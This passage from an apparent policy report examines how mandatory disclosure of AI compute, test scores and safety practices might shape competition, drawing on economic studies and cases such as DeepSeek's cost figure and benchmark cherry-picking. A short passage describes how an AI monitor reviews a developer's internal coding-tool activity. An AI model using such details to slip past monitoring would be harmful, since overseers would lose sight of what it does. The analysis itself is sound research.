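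Caruana and Einav's findings are the closest field evidence in this report that firms inflate a visible quantity to influence their rivals. They aren't evidence of cost signalling, because the firms in the model know each other's costs and would inflate their targets anyway. The pattern is also uneven, since GM's targets started about 15% too high and then only fell. The journal published fewer plans in the earliest months, when the other companies' targets were rising. Caruana and Einav also have to assume that the published targets matched the companies' real plans.

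Caruana and Einav's explanation seems to conflict with Doyle and Snyder's. If Ford builds more whenever GM announces more, GM can't discourage Ford by announcing a high target. But Caruana and Einav think both explanations can be true. Companies that all raise and then lower their targets will appear to follow one another, while news about demand may explain why one month differs from the next.

*Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure* (2021) offers another explanation, that the forecasts help car makers limit competition without an explicit agreement. In its model, firms disclose their plans and collude when demand is low, because a firm that cheats in a weak market gains little. Doyle and Snyder couldn't rule out collusion, since companies maximizing their joint profits would also raise their plans together when demand grew.

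However, a cartel can't use production plans to check whether a member cheated last month, so these forecasts would help it less than the published output figures in the earlier example.

Data centres take longer to build than cars, so plans for new factories may be a better comparison. Doyle and Snyder describe a 1997 study by Christensen and Caves of pulp and paper companies that announced new capacity. In competitive markets, a company was more likely to abandon its project if a rival later announced one too, as the cost-signalling argument would suggest, but in markets with few firms it was less likely to do so. Only a few companies develop frontier AI models, which is a reason to doubt that a large published capacity figure would make rivals build less.

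### Emissions that peers could compare

Laws on greenhouse-gas reporting are easier to evaluate than the car makers' voluntary plans because they apply to only some companies. Since October 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their total emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares industrial sites owned by these companies with sites owned by listed companies elsewhere in the EU. It uses emissions data that the sites already had to report under the EU's carbon-trading system.

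The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions per pound of sales fell by about 10%, so they did not achieve the cut just by selling less. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

Each site's emissions were already public before 2013, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies also gave data voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit. The new rule mainly made the total easier to find. An AI law could therefore change developers' conduct even if it only collected figures they had already published in different places.

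Downar and colleagues attribute the cut in emissions to pressure from investors, customers and employees. The companies changed their conduct because others could see the result, as a firm does when it signals its costs. But they weren't trying to make competitors produce less, and the public wanted the change. The same act also introduced other environmental reporting duties, which may have contributed to the cut. The data also can't show whether companies moved some of their emissions outside Europe.

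Publication can also improve safety. A US law made mining companies include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, although this information was already available to the regulator and the public. Downar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Christensen and others that found the mines became safer. This suggests that publishing AI evaluation results might improve safety too, although the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is much harder to measure than the number of mining injuries.

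The evidence on emissions disclosure is more relevant to competitors when companies read one another's figures. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) studies a US programme that requires thousands of industrial facilities to measure and report their emissions. Facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the figures became public. Tomar finds that they used their peers' figures to judge their own performance, and that measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect.

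The companies appear to have made the cuts out of concern about future laws, so they may have been responding to regulators as well as peers. The main weakness is the baseline, because many facilities had no comparable public record before the programme. Downar and colleagues note that Tomar had to estimate earlier emissions.

Companies may also cut emissions because a rival's cuts make them look bad. Ramadorai and Zeni (2021), in *Climate Regulation and Emissions Abatement*, used voluntary reports from North American companies from 2011 to 2017. A model in which each company decided alone couldn't explain how strongly companies reacted to the Paris climate agreement. A model with two companies fitted the data better, if each company's cuts made polluting less profitable for the other. This reputational effect was worth about 15% of what companies expected a future carbon charge to cost them.

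That estimate depends on the model's assumption that one company leads and the other follows. If the estimate is right, publication makes companies move in the same direction, towards lower emissions. Published safety results might affect AI developers similarly if customers compared the results. Published compute figures would have a different effect, because a larger total may impress customers and investors.

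Mandatory disclosure can raise costs for the companies that have to report. *Effects of Information-Based Regulation on Financial Outcomes* (Earnhart, Germeshausen and von Graevenitz, 2022) found that an EU register of industrial pollution raised both the revenues and the costs of the German companies that had to report, but didn't change their profits. Chinese companies may have fared worse. According to Downar and colleagues, Chen and others found in 2018 that a Chinese reporting mandate lowered local pollution but reduced companies' returns.

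### Recipes, patents and drug trials

Competitors can learn from emissions figures how well a company is doing, but not how it does it. US disclosure laws for shale gas revealed much more, because they required drilling companies to name the chemicals in the fluid they pump into rock to release the gas. The laws were introduced mainly for environmental reasons, and the companies objected that their recipes were valuable trade secrets.

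Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) could test that objection in *Learning by Viewing?* because they knew the recipe companies had used for each well before competitors could see it, and when it became available to them. After disclosure, companies' recipes became more alike in a way that suggests copying. Companies that chose carefully whom to copy got more productive wells, while the most productive companies, whose ideas others copied most often, innovated less.

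The trade-secret objection was therefore at least partly right. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier version of the research, also reports that competitors caught up but the leaders experimented less. The leaders probably did so because new ideas had become less valuable to them, not to signal to rivals. The evidence of copying is indirect, since companies could also arrive at similar recipes by buying from the same suppliers or discovering the same improvements independently.

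Publishing results can also encourage companies to wait for one another's results. A company that owns land next to a rival's gas well can learn from the rival's results before paying to drill its own. Covert and Sweeney's *Secrecy Rules and Exploratory Investment* models two firms under a rule that reveals only returns above a set level. Raising that level reduces the waiting, but the firms learn less from each other. An AI developer might similarly wait for a rival to publish the results of an expensive test. The model supports caution about publishing every result, but it also implies that secrecy makes companies repeat one another's mistakes.

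Clinical trial results are the closest parallel to AI evaluation results, because competitors can learn from them whether an approach works. Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) studied how drug companies reacted when a competitor's project failed. A failure leaves more of the market to the remaining companies, which should encourage them to continue, but it also suggests that their own drugs may fail. The second effect was stronger. Companies became more than twice as likely to end a project when the failed one targeted the same disease with the same technology.

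Similarly, a published AI result could show rivals that a training method is worth trying or abandoning, but only if they know which method produced the result. A company that learned only that a rival's model had scored badly could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Krieger's study also doesn't isolate the effect of a disclosure law, because companies can learn about failures from press releases and investor reports.

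The evidence on patent disclosure is mixed. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required companies to publish most patent applications after 18 months, even if the patent office later rejected them. *Disclosure, Co-opetition, and Disruptive Investment* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2021) cites one earlier study of the law that found more innovation, another that found no effect, and a third that found that the disclosing companies' rivals innovated more.

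Boot and Vladimirov find more inventions of very high value and of marginal value, but fewer in between. Average innovation could therefore stay the same even if a disclosure law changed which projects companies pursued. A study of AI that only counted new models could miss such a change.

### Accounts, prices and softer competition

Company accounts can reveal a firm's costs more directly than its output does. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke studied rules that make companies publish accounts. According to Boot and Vladimirov, the study found that profits and innovation fell at small companies and rose at large ones. Boot and Vladimirov also cite a 2016 study by Bernard, which found that disclosure can guide new rivals into a market.

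These results are consistent with competitors using accounts to estimate costs, but they could also mean that competitors used the accounts to find profitable customers or products to copy. The difference between small and large companies matters for AI policy because California's law requires the fullest reports only from large developers. A small developer can therefore learn from larger ones without revealing as much about itself.

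Publishing the prices companies charge can weaken competition. In 1993 the Danish competition authority, hoping to increase competition, began to publish the prices that individual companies actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Within a year, average prices for those grades rose by 15% to 20%. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard examined the case in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) and found that neither growing demand nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They concluded that publication had weakened price competition. Companies could no longer hide discounts from their rivals.

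Other disclosure laws may have had a similar effect even though they did not make prices public. Boot and Vladimirov find that markups, the gap between prices and costs, rose at the companies most affected by the patent law. The increase was concentrated among companies that sold similar products, which have the most to gain from competing less. Markups also rose after the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 increased what drug and biotechnology companies had to disclose, including the results of clinical trials.

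Boot and Vladimirov explain this with a model in which companies cooperate on existing products while competing to develop new ones. A mandate helps them cooperate because each company has to report in bad years as well as good ones and can't hide signs that it has broken an informal understanding. A right to redact, like the one in the US state AI laws, would weaken this effect.

In this model, higher profits don't necessarily hurt innovation, because they make it easier to raise money for risky research. But they also give a company more to lose from replacing its existing products. The evidence for cooperation is indirect, since markups could have risen because the companies' products improved.

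*Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* (Bourveau, She and Žaldokas, 2016) finds that US companies voluntarily gave more detail about their customers, contracts and products in financial reports after governments increased their enforcement against cartels. Companies that changed their disclosures went on to earn higher profits. They may have used public reports to coordinate once secret meetings had become riskier. Alternatively, companies with good prospects may have had more to tell investors.

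Shared ownership may strengthen competitors' incentive to collude tacitly through disclosure. Pawliczek, Skinner and Zechman argue in *Facilitating Tacit Collusion* that voluntary disclosure helps managers of competing companies with the same owners maximize their joint profits. Regulators would have more reason to worry about such collusion if the same investors held large stakes in several AI developers.

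Sharing information does not always raise prices. The Supreme Court declared a US lumber association's information exchange illegal (Doyle and Snyder), but a 1988 study by Alexander found that forming the association had no measurable effect on the gap between prices and costs. The risk of collusion depends on what companies publish and how easily they can act on it.

### Comparing the evidence

The table compares the main studies. "Voluntary" means that no law required companies to publish the information.

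| Study | What became public | Comparison | Result | Likely channel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle and Snyder | Car production plans (voluntary) | Plans and output after rivals' announcements | GM planned 196 more cars for every extra 1,000 in Ford's plan | Inference about demand | No period without publication |
| Caruana and Einav | The same plans | Targets and eventual output | Targets peaked about 10% too high | Commitment to high output | Real plans and costs not observed |
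| Downar and colleagues | UK companies' total emissions | Listed companies elsewhere in the EU | Emissions about 8% lower | Public pressure | Other reporting duties began at the same time |
| Tomar | US facilities' emissions | Emissions before and after disclosure | Emissions 7.9% lower | Comparison with peers | Earlier emissions estimated |
| Fetter and colleagues | Chemicals used in gas wells | Recipes before and after rivals could see them | Recipes converged and leaders innovated less | Imitation | Copying not directly observed |
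| Krieger | Failed drug projects | Projects with and without relevant news | Companies more than twice as likely to stop the most similar projects | Learning from failure | No disclosure law isolated |
| Breuer and colleagues | Company accounts | Small and large companies | Innovation fell at small companies and rose at large ones | Unclear | Accounts reveal many things at once |
| Albæk and colleagues | Concrete prices | Prices before and after publication | Prices rose 15–20% | Coordination | One product in one country |
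| Boot and Vladimirov | Patent applications and drug research | Companies more and less affected by the laws | Markups rose | Coordination | Better products could also raise markups |
| Bourveau and colleagues | Customers, contracts and products (voluntary) | Disclosures before and after tougher cartel enforcement | More detail, then higher profits | Coordination | Companies with good prospects may disclose more |

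The evidence that rivals learn from published information is much stronger than the evidence that companies distort it to mislead or impress them. Gas companies seem to have copied each other's recipes, drug companies learned from each other's failures, and industrial facilities compared their emissions. Only Caruana and Einav find a pattern that looks like companies inflating a quantity to influence competitors, and their explanation does not involve private information about costs.

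This may partly reflect how hard distortion is to detect. Researchers can see copying in what a rival does next, but to measure distortion they have to know what a company would have done without disclosure. Doyle and Snyder cite research that found little misreporting among members of the Sugar Institute, an American trade association. Members who reported accurately could still have changed what they produced.

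### How close these industries are to AI

A few large companies dominate the car industry, as in frontier AI, and in both industries companies have to plan production before they know how much they will sell. But by 1965 car makers had been competing for decades and probably had a good idea of each other's costs. They were most uncertain about how many cars people would buy next month. AI developers know less about what their rivals spend, so they may learn more about costs from a published quantity than car makers did.

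They are also unsure about future demand, so a rival's larger capacity could instead lead them to build more of their own. The car study suggests that regulators should take this possibility at least as seriously as the possibility that a large figure discourages competitors.

Car makers announced plans they could still change, whereas a law on compute would probably make developers report what they had already used. Developers couldn't revise those figures to test their rivals' reactions. But they can announce a data centre years before it opens, and contracts for chips and electricity make such a plan expensive to abandon. Caruana and Einav's explanation may therefore apply better to announced data centres than to annual compute reports.

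The shale evidence applies closely to training methods and datasets, which competitors could use almost immediately. It applies only loosely to compute, because knowing how much a developer used gives rivals little to copy. Evaluation results fall in between, because competitors can learn from a high score that something is possible and may then spend money on working out how to do it.

AI developers have less protection from copying than drug companies do. A drug company usually has a patent on a drug before it publishes trial results, and a competitor's own trials take years. AI developers rely more on secrecy, and a competitor may be able to try a new training method within months. But drug regulators examine trial evidence closely, while AI developers choose and run many of their own tests. Competitors should be more cautious about learning from a score that the developer had a chance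 to manipulate.

The concrete market is a poor comparison for AI. Concrete is heavy, so customers have to buy it from nearby suppliers, and it varies little between companies, whereas AI models differ in quality and can serve customers anywhere. AI developers also post many of their prices already, so a disclosure law would reveal less. The comparison works better for large business contracts, where discounts are often confidential. A law that revealed those discounts or the amount of computing behind each contract could make secret price cuts much harder.

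A better test for AI would compare the same developers before and after their figures became public. The EU already collects training compute figures in confidence. If it later published some developers' figures, it could compare changes in their compute use with changes among developers whose figures stayed confidential. It would have to keep the decision to publish secret until it had collected the pre-publication data, because developers that expected publication might change their behaviour early.

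## What AI firms publish and how competitors have responded

No AI law yet requires developers to publish their training compute, so nobody can compare what developers did before and after such a law. But developers publish some figures voluntarily, and their competitors have sometimes reacted in public.

### Test scores are common, compute figures are rare

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information that each could publish about its leading model. Nine of the items concern compute. The table shows the share of items that some of the developers disclosed in three categories.

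| Developer and model | Compute | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 11% | 25% | 20% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 11% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 22% | 50% | 20% |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 44% | 50% | 20% |
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| *Average of all 13* | 26% | 40% | 32% |

Only IBM and Writer, a smaller company that sells to businesses, disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute, based on estimates by the research organization Epoch AI. Rivals can therefore see exact figures mainly for models that pose little competitive threat to them.

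Some developers now disclose less. AI21 Labs published a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but gave none in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late, according to Stanford University (2025). The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues had replaced or changed most of the items. They finished scoring before California's SB 53 took effect, so the 2025 results are a useful baseline for judging the law.

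Twelve of the 13 developers published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results from pre-release risk tests when their models came out. Wan and colleagues suggest one reason is that good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose its developer to lawsuits.

Rivals can't easily check developers' capability scores. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No developer disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so rivals can't tell how much of a high score comes from training on them.

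### Why developers keep compute secret

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, because many companies wanted to build the same thing. His stated concern was that rivals would imitate the model, not that they would work out OpenAI's costs.

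Google published the size and training compute of its PaLM model in 2022 but withheld the size of PaLM 2 in May 2023. It was probably reacting more to ChatGPT than to OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4. The Washington Post reported that Google's head of AI told staff in February 2023, a month before the GPT-4 report, to hold back research because of ChatGPT's success.

Developers still protect these figures. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), allows outside reviewers to criticize the company publicly but not to reveal "proprietary details such as model architecture, cost, or size".

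Nearly all the leading developers keep their training compute secret, although theory predicts that an efficient developer will publish its figures voluntarily and that rivals will take silence as a sign of high costs. With so many developers silent, it would be odd for a rival to conclude that they are all inefficient. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies deliberately withhold the figures because they see compute as a competitive advantage. If so, a law requiring publication would reveal figures that companies wouldn't otherwise disclose.

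A developer's total computing capacity is a partial exception. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and by Epoch's central estimate it also had the most capacity at the end of 2025. This fits the theory that the company with the most flattering figure will publish it. But OpenAI was also trying to attract investors, so it might have published the figure even if no competitor would see it.

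### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The clearest case of competitors responding to a compute figure began in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with a technical report. DeepSeek stated how many hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run at each stage of training and calculated the cost by assuming a rental rate of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
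|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training to shape its behaviour | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

A rival could check whether these hours were plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the main run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported hours, each H800 chip would have had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, which it can do. The total is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's, so the best-known compute disclosure in AI concerns a model that falls below both.

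DeepSeek stated that its cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the development of R1. The final training run's share of total cost can vary widely between firms. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $10 million on a model, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run. At Writer, the final run made up about 80% of the cost. If DeepSeek's main run had been 20% of its total, V3 would have cost about $27 million, while at 80% it would have cost less than $7 million. A rival that knew only the cost of the final run could not tell which estimate was closer.

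Stock markets barely reacted in the month after DeepSeek published the cost figure for its V3 model in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step, and the company's app soon topped Apple's download chart in the United States. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which cut the company's value by nearly $600 billion. The V3 cost figure hadn't changed, but investors now had evidence that a cheaply trained model could lead to one that competed with OpenAI's best. They seem to have reacted to the low cost and R1's capability together.

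Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so the fall in its share price shows that investors expected weaker demand for chips, not that DeepSeek's rivals planned to build less. Meta had announced on 24 January that it would invest $60–65 billion in 2025, and in April it raised that range to $64–72 billion. Microsoft kept to its plan to spend about $80 billion on data centres that financial year. In early February, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion.

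According to the cost-signalling argument, rivals will cut output when they learn that a competitor has low costs. These companies' spending increases are evidence against a large discouraging effect. They don't show that DeepSeek's figure made the companies build more, because the companies had probably planned much of the spending already and their data centres also serve other businesses.

One likely explanation is that DeepSeek had also published the V3 model and described how it trained it, so rivals could use the same methods to cut their own costs. In the earlier two-firm example, if only A's cost falls from 30 to 18, B cuts its output from 30 units to 26. If B can copy A's methods and its own cost also falls to 18, B raises its output to 34.

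Rivals also saw the news as a sign of future demand. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox on 27 January, the idea that total use of a resource may rise as it becomes more efficient to use.

DeepSeek's disclosure of V3's training cost led a rival to disclose something about its own costs. In an essay responding to the figure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and that V3's cost was roughly in line with the industry's existing trend. To make the comparison, he revealed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which gave him a political reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

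OpenAI's response is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward, and on 31 January OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, which non-paying users could also try. But OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so the release date is poor evidence of a response. OpenAI's decision in February to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning is better evidence. R1 already showed its reasoning, and Altman credited R1 with the change. In that case, OpenAI was responding to a feature of DeepSeek's product, not to its compute figure.

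### Choosing scores with rivals in view

AI companies try to compare well with their rivals. In February 2025, xAI published a chart that showed Grok 3 beating OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics exam. The chart included a score for Grok 3 based on the most common answer in 64 attempts but left out the equivalent score for o3-mini. OpenAI employees objected publicly, and an xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

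Two months later Meta advertised Llama 4's high rank on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version the public could download. LMArena then tightened its rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a later study of the site by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result will look better partly through luck.

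Companies may also choose when to publish a score. On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's fall, Alibaba released a new version of its Qwen model and claimed it outperformed DeepSeek V3. The release came on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, when most people in China are off work, so Alibaba was probably reacting to DeepSeek, though it didn't say so.

All three companies were also trying to impress customers and investors, and probably would have done so even if no rival had seen the scores. The cases are evidence that developers choose flattering comparisons, but not that any developer changed how much it built in order to influence a competitor's plans.

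Some safety policies do require developers to read their rivals' results. Anthropic's policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| None will soon match its own highly capable model | Delay development as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
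| All those with highly capable models can strongly argue that they have contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| One has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Here, a model counts as "highly capable" roughly if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is probably helping to double the pace of AI progress.

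Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Requiring firms to publish evaluation results could therefore make the first two commitments easier to apply. The third also depends on what the safety measure costs a competitor, which firms usually keep secret. These commitments are promises about future conduct, so they are weaker evidence than a case in which Anthropic delayed a model because of a competitor's published results.

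OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly that it was making the adjustment. Depending on what it revealed, the same published report could therefore lead one developer to strengthen its safeguards and another to weaken them.

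### The first reports under California's law

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Anthropic published one in December 2025, separate from its voluntary policy. It had supported the law partly because a legal duty would stop companies from quietly dropping their safety practices as competition increased. This suggests that developers may welcome a disclosure law because it also binds their rivals.

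A watchdog group, not a competitor, started the first public dispute over a company's compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said the company had not put in place the special safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

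The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Companies might therefore write vaguer commitments, because critics can more easily show that a company has broken a precise one. The OpenAI dispute doesn't show that this is happening, since the ambiguity could have been an ordinary drafting mistake.

At least one major report contains visible redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the company's voluntary policy, omits an appendix and part of its description of who can approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic cites public safety for both omissions. The policy also permits redactions to protect trade secrets, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction and usually to explain it briefly.

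A rival can learn little about costs from these redactions, unlike the one in the earlier two-firm example. A risk report doesn't have to include training compute, so Anthropic can omit it without marking a redaction.

Anthropic still reveals a lot about its safety practices. For example, an AI system checks at least 10% of the code changes and commands from the company's coding tool for more than 90% of its employees. The system flags about 10,000 items a week, and after further filtering, a researcher reads the full records of about 20. A rival could copy this arrangement or judge how much effort it would take to match it. Copying it would benefit the public, unlike copying a way to make a dangerous model more capable.

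The reports that developers send to the AI Office are confidential, so nobody outside the EU's institutions can make the same comparison for them. Competitors wouldn't know whether a developer's reports contained much more detail than its public documents or hardly any more.

### Models that rivals can't see

Published results can also understate a developer's capabilities, because it may be using better models internally. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release" model, according to KQED. A rival that had judged OpenAI by GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would have underestimated it. OpenAI disclosed the stronger model while explaining a security failure rather than by publishing the model's results.

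The gap between a firm's internal and released models can be small at other times. Anthropic said in its February report that none of its internal models was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which it had already released. Rivals could conclude that Anthropic wasn't holding back a better model at that point, though it had used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. Anthropic expects to publish these reports every three to six months, so if it developed a stronger model soon after one report, rivals could remain unaware of it until the next.

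If Anthropic regularly made statements of this kind and then left one out of a report, its rivals might guess that it had a stronger model in development. A developer that wants to be able to keep such a model secret may therefore prefer never to make the statement.

### What competitors can already estimate

Rivals would learn less from mandatory compute disclosure if they already had good estimates. Epoch AI estimates developers' compute from financial filings, analysts' estimates, developers' statements about power use and its own study of data centres. It expresses each developer's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The figures below cover all the compute each developer used in December 2025 for research, training and serving users.

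| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Range compared with the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | −28% to +25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | −36% to +61% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | −29% to +44% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | −39% to +64% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | −10% to +14% |

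In April, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's capacity, measured in electrical power, was 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch's central estimates give this some support, putting Anthropic's computing power at 68% of OpenAI's. The two measures differ because some chips do more work per watt. The comparison isn't a fully independent check, because Epoch also uses other analysts' estimates.

The ranges are too wide to reveal a difference as small as the 17% gap in output between low-cost and high-cost developers in the worked example, except perhaps for SpaceXAI. An exact figure would therefore give rivals new information, especially about Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, because both share computing capacity with the rest of their parent companies and Epoch doesn't know exactly how the companies divide it.

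A published figure may still leave a lot of uncertainty. OpenAI disclosed how much power its computing fleet used, but Epoch's range for the fleet's computing power extends about a quarter above and below its central estimate. Published figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch estimates that its computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more computation with the same power.

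Environmental figures can help rivals estimate how much compute a training run used. Wan and colleagues quote Meta's estimate that training Llama 4 produced 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases. If each kilowatt-hour produced 0.4 kilograms of emissions, Meta would have used about 5 million kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 700-watt chip for about 7.1 million hours. Meta's documentation gives 7.38 million chip-hours, so a rival could have made a good estimate from the emissions alone. Lawmakers who want to keep compute confidential would also have to consider rules on disclosing energy use and emissions.

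Stock market rules can lead developers to disclose what they spend on compute. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents disclosed their spending on compute for research and development. These disclosures are closer to a legal mandate than DeepSeek's report is, and spending figures are more useful than a count of operations for working out costs.

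Epoch used the documents to study whether companies that follow the leaders need fewer experiments and can spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax's spending fitted this idea, but Z.ai's didn't. A rival would have trouble judging either company's efficiency from the share spent on final runs, because a low share could mean wasteful experiments or an ambitious research programme.

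Some competitors can see much more than Epoch can. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Google competes with Anthropic and also rents computing power to it. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rents some of its capacity to both Anthropic and Google. These suppliers know how much their customers rent from them and at what price, though contracts may restrict which of their employees can use that information. They would learn less from a law that made all developers publish their compute than a competitor without a cloud business would.
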